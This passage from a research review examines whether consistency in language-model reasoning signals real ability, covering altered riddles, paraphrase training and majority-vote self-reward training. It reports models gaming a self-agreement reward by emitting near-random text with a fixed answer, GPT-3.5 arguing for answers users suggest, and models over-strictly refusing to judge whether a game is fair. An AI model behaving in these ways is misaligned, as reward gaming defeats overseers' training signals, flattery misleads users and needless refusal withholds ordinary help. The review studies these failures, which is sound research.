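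To look for a cause, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali" but replaced one head's activity with its activity for a slightly different sentence. They classed the head as sensitive to content if changing "painting" to "mountain" affected the answer more than changing "North" to "South" did, and as sensitive to abstract structure if the change in relation had the larger effect.

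The models had heads of both kinds. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the models' resemblance to people and their accuracy more than switching off the other kind did. Sensitivity to content therefore contributed to right answers as well as mistakes. This makes sense for everyday questions, where the particular objects usually matter.

This is another reason not to treat reasoning and pattern matching as opposites. People can reconsider such a question and see their mistake, so one failure shows only that a familiar pattern overrode the details of that problem.

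The two studies can also be reconciled if people and models both rely on learned patterns, because they should make similar mistakes only where they have learned the same patterns. Both have learned that stoves heat soup, but models have probably read famous riddles with their answers many times, while most people have seen far fewer of them. Altered problems would then test how strongly familiar patterns control a solver's answers, and people's results on the same problems would be the natural standard of comparison.

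### Ambiguous edits and assumed typing errors

Some apparent failures are reasonable answers to badly edited questions. In the Chinese version of the altered car problem, the cars clearly drive away from each other. The published English translation has them travel "in the opposite directions", which could also describe two cars approaching each other. Yan and colleagues report that o1 failed the English version too, but a model that calculates a meeting time from it is not clearly wrong.

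In another riddle from Fascendini and colleagues, two fathers and two sons share three fish equally, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, so the intended answer is four people, though three people could still have one each with one fish left over. The researchers had planned to accept only the intended answers, but in their main results they also accepted others that made logical sense. This raised people's score on the original riddles from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent.

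Studdiford and Lupyan's questions are also open to interpretation. People usually mention things because they are relevant, so someone who hears that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. In the main experiment, participants chose between two options and could not explain this reading.

A model might also assume that the user has made a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant, which can be helpful because people often misquote familiar puzzles. Yan and colleagues tested for this assumption by telling models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The instruction raised scores on the altered problems by about five points on average, still 47 points below the scores on the original problems without the instruction. O1 rose from 30 to 41 per cent and GPT-4.5 from 27 to 37 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 rose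 only from 23 to 26 per cent.

The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82 to 44 per cent. The researchers found that models often became too strict about ordinary phrasing. For example, some refused to say whether a game was fair because the question did not define fairness.

In 32 of the altered problems, the correct response is that no solution exists. Without help, none of the models gave this response more than 15 per cent of the time. With both the instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13 to 58 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3 to 11 per cent. GPT-4.5 may have been able to identify many of the unsolvable problems but answered as if every problem had a solution. Alternatively, the example may have made it more likely to call any problem unsolvable. Researchers could check this by mixing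 in solvable problems.

The table lists evidence that would help to tell these explanations apart.

| Why the answer was wrong | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|
| The model recited a familiar solution | The written working uses the old condition without comment, even after an instruction to take the wording literally |
| The edit was ambiguous | People disagree about the answer, or the model's answer fits another valid reading |
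| The model assumed a typing error | The response mentions the supposed error, or the model answers correctly once told that the wording is right |
| The new problem was harder | The model makes ordinary mistakes, and also fails unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty |

Evidence that a model has memorised a riddle does not show whether it is reciting the answer or assuming that the changed word is a typing error. A model may be more likely to treat the change as a mistake when it knows the riddle well, so both explanations predict more failures on well-known riddles. Telling the model to read the problem literally is a better test, because a model that had noticed the change should be able to follow that instruction. On RoR-Bench, the instruction recovered only a small part of the drop in performance, so assumed typing errors are unlikely to be the main cause there.

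### Comparing the wording of the solutions

None of this evidence directly tests style consistency, because the main results are all about whether answers are right. A direct test would give a model an original problem, a paraphrase and an altered version, and compare the wording of its three responses:

G = S(R₀, Rₚ) − S(R₀, Rₐ)

Here S is a similarity score such as RCScore, and R₀, Rₚ and Rₐ are the responses to the original, the paraphrase and the altered version. With ROUGE-L as the score, the model that recites the cowboy riddle has a gap of 0, because all three of its responses are the same. The model that reasons has a gap of 1 − 0.21, or 0.79.

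How large the gap should be depends on the edit. If the teacher in the pencil problem borrows 15 pencils instead of giving them away, a model can correctly adapt its solution by changing only "Subtract 15 to get 45" to "Add 15 to get 75" and updating the final number. The ROUGE-L between its old and new solutions is then 0.82, so a small gap would not be evidence of recitation. The test works best with edits that require a different method, like those in RoR-Bench.

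Huang and colleagues made part of this measurement. When a model's wrong answer to an edited problem matched the correct answer to the original, they calculated the edit distance between its full responses to the two problems, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They then divided this distance by the length of the response to the original problem. A value of 0 means the texts are identical, and the value can exceed 1 if the response to the edited problem is much longer.

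GPT-4o repeated the original answer in 14 of its 169 errors on the hard edits, and the average distance between its responses to the original and edited problems was 0.78. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 13 of its 171 errors, with an average distance of 0.74. Across all 18 models, the researchers found only one identical pair of responses. They concluded that models seldom recited text word for word and more often misread or ignored the new condition.

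If that is right, a model can repeat an old solution in new words, and a similarity score based on wording may miss the repetition. But the distances are hard to interpret without a comparison, because two responses to the same prompt, or to a paraphrase of it, might differ just as much. The researchers also measured only responses that repeated the original answer, so their results don't show whether a model's wording changes more when it adapts correctly.

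A fuller study would measure the gap for many models, include repeated prompts as a baseline, and report correct and incorrect responses separately. It could then check whether models with a high CRS adapt better to altered problems than equally accurate models with a low CRS. Jang and colleagues' hypothesis predicts they would, but if high consistency came mostly from reused templates, the high-CRS models would do worse.

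## Experiments that train models for consistency or style

Training experiments can help explain why consistency and accuracy are correlated, because researchers can change one and measure the effect on the other. If ability causes consistency, training that makes a model better at solving problems should also make it more consistent. Jang and colleagues' hypothesis requires only this effect. Improving a model by training it to be consistent would also require the reverse, that making a model more consistent makes it better at solving problems.

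Most of the experiments measured whether answers stayed correct or stayed the same. Only a few measured how similar the solutions were, and none computed CRS.

### Training for consistency

Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, fine-tuned two small existing models, meaning they trained them further, on GSM8K problems whose solutions were short computer programs. For the pencil problem, the program would multiply the number of boxes by the pencils in each and subtract the pencils given away. The same program works for any numbers, so a model that has learned the method should solve every version of the problem. The researchers tested the models on 1,121 problems and 6,701 versions with new numbers.

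| Llama 3.1-8B, writing programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original problems | 83.6% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy on versions with new numbers | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Gap between the two | 14.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Problems wrong in the original and every version | 20 | 48 |

Accuracy rose, but the gap hardly closed, and there were more problems on which the model got every version wrong. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues call this "consistency without correctness" and conclude that models "learn to fail the same way".

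Zhou and colleagues' own counts support a more favourable reading. They imply that the number of problems answered correctly in every version, including the original, rose from about 510 to about 780 for Llama and from about 240 to about 410 for Mistral. This was a far larger increase than in the number of problems answered incorrectly in every version, and the remaining errors became concentrated in fewer problems. About 8 per cent of the new versions have a wrong answer in the answer key, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing those versions changes the gap only modestly.

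The stronger evidence against a general gain in reasoning is that the improvement did not transfer. When the fine-tuned models wrote ordinary worked solutions instead of programs, they were not reliably more consistent. On the harder MATH problems, their accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. Zhou and colleagues call the gains "representation-bound", meaning they depend on the format of the solution, but did not examine the models' internal representations.

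Other researchers have trained models on paraphrases. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, fine-tuned three small models to restate each multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. The consistency score is

XParaCon = −log₂(average spread)

where the spread is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of a question. Each extra point on this score means that the average spread has halved. The table shows the results for mathematics.

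| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 73.8 | 68.5 | 1.92 | 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.4 | 40.5 | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.49 | 4.86 |

Llama became more consistent but less accurate, Mistral did the opposite, and only Qwen improved on both. On general-knowledge questions, all three improved on both. Choi selected the questions because Llama's results on them varied with the wording, so almost any change to Llama would probably have made it look more consistent. The study also lacks a comparison group trained on the same questions without the paraphrasing step, so some of the gains may come from training on those questions rather than from the paraphrasing.

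In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3-8B on deliberately difficult paraphrases of factual questions, then tested it on new questions in up to eight wordings each. The share of questions it got right every time rose from 6.1 to 16.9 per cent, while the share it got right at least once fell from 38.3 to 35.4 per cent. The model became better at giving answers it could already sometimes produce, which fits Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the training mainly stabilised existing knowledge.

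Training a model to ignore one kind of irrelevant change may not help with another. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to argue for whatever answer a user suggested. They collected the model's reasoning on prompts without a suggestion and trained it to give the same reasoning when the prompt included one. This reduced the effect of suggestions by 86 per cent on new tasks, and that of eight other biases by an average of 37 per cent.

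The training did not make the model's answers more stable across ten paraphrases of each question. Their entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after, where 1 bit corresponds to an even split between two answers. A comparison model trained on prompts without suggestions also scored 1.10. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room to improve.

Consistency is most attractive as a training target where the correct answers aren't known. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld considers it for philosophy, where people may disagree about the answer to a question but agree that rewording the question shouldn't change it. As a crude substitute for training, Oesterheld had GPT-5 Nano rate criticisms of arguments under 116 random combinations of prompt and temperature. Inconsistency between its ratings of reworded criticisms correlated with rating errors at 0.24, but for Claude Haiku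 3 the correlation was only 0.03. Picking the most consistent prompt would therefore have improved the ratings slightly at best.

### How consistency changes between training stages

The best evidence that greater ability makes models more consistent comes from comparing them before and after training that improves their mathematics. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paraphrased each of 100 competition problems three times. They gave each model 16 attempts at every paraphrase and counted the paraphrase as solved if at least one attempt was right.

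For each family, they compared a base model, a version they fine-tuned on worked solutions, and the finished version released by the developer. They sampled 48 responses to each problem in its original wording and measured how much the responses differed. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the embeddings of two responses, which is 0 if the embeddings are identical.

| Model | Stage | Solved in all three paraphrases | Responses giving the commonest answer | Distance between responses |
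|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | Base | 26% | 19.6% | 0.31 |
| | Fine-tuned | 58% | 36.7% | 0.12 |
| | Released | 84% | 70.1% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base | 5% | 7.4% | 0.74 |
| | Fine-tuned | 21% | 11.4% | 0.26 |
| | Released | 20% | 10.5% | 0.22 |

In Qwen 3-4B, ability, answer consistency and similarity between responses rose together. Among the problems it solved in at least one of the three paraphrases, the share it failed in at least one other fell from 51 per cent before training to 6 per cent in the released version. Qwen 3-8B, not shown in the table, followed the same pattern, and the share it solved in all three paraphrases rose from 33 to 65 to 87 per cent.

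Across the nine models, the similarity of a model's responses also correlates strongly with the share of problems it solved in all three paraphrases (Spearman correlation 0.92, calculated from the published tables). This is consistent with the hypothesis, but the nine models come from only three base models, and the same training could have taught both a uniform way of writing and better mathematics. Embeddings also capture meaning more than style. Some of the difference between base and trained models may arise because base models do not reliably finish a solution and stop, since their response lengths varied far more.

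In the DeepSeek models, the three measures did not all improve together. The released version was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its responses were slightly more alike than the fine-tuned version's, and it gave far fewer distinct answers per problem (9.8 against 28.6), but it did not solve more problems in all three paraphrases. Li and colleagues warn against treating uniform reasoning as reliable unless correctness and consistency across wordings also improve.

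This comparison does not show that reinforcement learning generally fails to improve consistency. DeepSeek applied it to its own fine-tuned model, so the researchers' fine-tuned version does not show what DeepSeek's model was like before reinforcement learning. The developer of the released Qwen models in the comparison used distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, instead of reinforcement learning.

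### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning normally needs a way to check answers. Some researchers have replaced the answer key with a vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen 2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer as correct. Each solution earned

r = 1 if its answer matches the majority, and 0 otherwise

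At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. At its best, the model was roughly twice as accurate on three competition tests as it was before training. On the hardest of the three training sets, however, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps (updates to the model's parameters) and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

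This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before training, agreement was a useful sign of correctness. Once training rewarded agreement, the model could increase it either by solving more problems or by repeating itself. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that gives an identical response to every question earns the highest possible reward. Such a model would also have a perfect CRS.

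He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically how voting strengthens whatever a model already prefers. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer. If training on the current votes ran to completion, the new share would be

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and is larger when training can move the model further from its starting point. With k = 2, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar argument that voting drives the probability of a model's favoured answer towards 1.

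He and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confident responses. For 22 of them, training only reinforced the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong. On a large set of problems, they tried many settings for five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

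Other studies have found the same divergence between agreement and accuracy:

- When researchers trained Qwen 2.5-7B on AIME problems for *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster with voting than with true answers, but accuracy was no better.
- Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that only models already specialised in mathematics benefited from voting. A general Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.
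- *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a run in which the accuracy of the model's responses fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent while its reward rose.

Co-Reward, a variant that He and colleagues describe, comes especially close to rewarding answer consistency. A response earns credit for matching the majority answer to the original question and further credit for matching the majority answer to a paraphrase. This discourages answers that depend on a particular wording, but the basic loophole remains, because a model that always gives the same answer would still earn full credit.

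Two remedies can help, but both need some true answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak, and stopping training there. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, in one study, true answers for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Why wrong votes can still help

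The early gains are surprising because majority answers are often wrong. One reason for the gains is that the rewards are much more accurate than the majority answers. In one case in *Checking the Checkers*, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. If the majority wrongly answers 55 to the pencil problem, for example, a response of 17 still correctly earns nothing because it is also wrong.

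*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers another explanation. Each training step updates the model's parameters using many problems at once. With 64 or more problems per step, the reward for a given problem accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's response to it, so a wrong vote has little effect on the response to that problem. If the errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the correct rewards push it in a common direction.

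To test this, the researchers compared the direction of updates based on true answers with the direction when some rewards were wrong. A score of 1 meant the directions were the same, 0 meant they were unrelated, and a negative score meant they were opposed. The score stayed at about 1 when the researchers reversed about 20 per cent of the rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share according to response length. Reversing 31 per cent by length lowered the score to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

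Errors that share a pattern thus do far more damage than random ones. This suggests that voting is riskiest where a model has systematic misconceptions, as on TruthfulQA, and safer where its mistakes are specific to each problem.

The model could also improve on problems it had never trained on. Qwen 3-4B's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected from resampling alone. He and colleagues also trained a model on six problems where it mostly rewarded its own mistakes, and it still learned to solve two other problems.

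In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training on majority votes improved accuracy less than training on true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with majority votes and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. The accuracy of single responses rose by 23.7 and 26.2 percentage points respectively. Voting mostly taught the model to give its most common answer on the first attempt, which made it much more consistent and, because that answer was usually right, more accurate. These runs lasted only about 20 steps, whereas other models collapsed after hundreds of steps.

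The collapses are strong evidence against using agreement as the only training target, but much weaker evidence about whether consistency is informative in models not trained for it. A proxy that is useful for measurement can still fail as a target, as torcetrapib's effect on cholesterol showed.

### Copying how a stronger model writes

Gudibande and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained to imitate a stronger model learned its style but not its ability. If such a model also learned to write in the same style under every instruction, it could have a high CRS and still reason poorly.

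More recent work on distillation complicates the idea that style is superficial. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3-4B on 45,000 problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They gave the base and fine-tuned models 224 attempts each at every AIME problem, spread across the original, paraphrases, translations and versions with new numbers. The base model solved 47 per cent of the problems at least once, and the fine-tuned model solved 77 per cent. The fine-tuned model's responses were also more alike.

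In a more controlled comparison, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2-3B on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, giving some copies full reasoning traces and others only the final solutions. All the copies then went through reinforcement learning with limited or unreliable feedback. When that feedback came from only eight problems or from majority votes, only the copies trained on full traces improved substantially. An AI judge also found that these copies' written steps supported their answers more often.

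These results are compatible with the earlier failure of imitation. A model sometimes needs its written steps to reach the answer, so copying the habit of writing them can change how it calculates the answer, while copying a confident tone does not.

However, neither experiment separates form from content, because a reasoning trace contains both correct mathematics and a way of laying it out. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same correct solutions. For the first copy, each solution would keep the same wording under every instruction. For the second, it would be reworded each time. If the first copy had a much higher CRS but did no better on altered problems, its consistency would be a learned style rather than a sign of reasoning.

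Self-generated rewards can also change style for the worse. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for the total probability of its response, it wrote shorter and shorter answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average uncertainty per token, it padded its answers with repetition. In both cases the model became more confident in its own text without becoming more accurate.

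Variety is also an unreliable sign of ability. In another experiment by Rahman and colleagues, Llama models produced more varied reasoning than Qwen models during training on eight mathematics problems, but improved less on new ones. Many of Llama's correct answers came with steps that did not support them. When the researchers counted only responses whose steps supported the answer, Llama's reasoning was no more varied than Qwen's.
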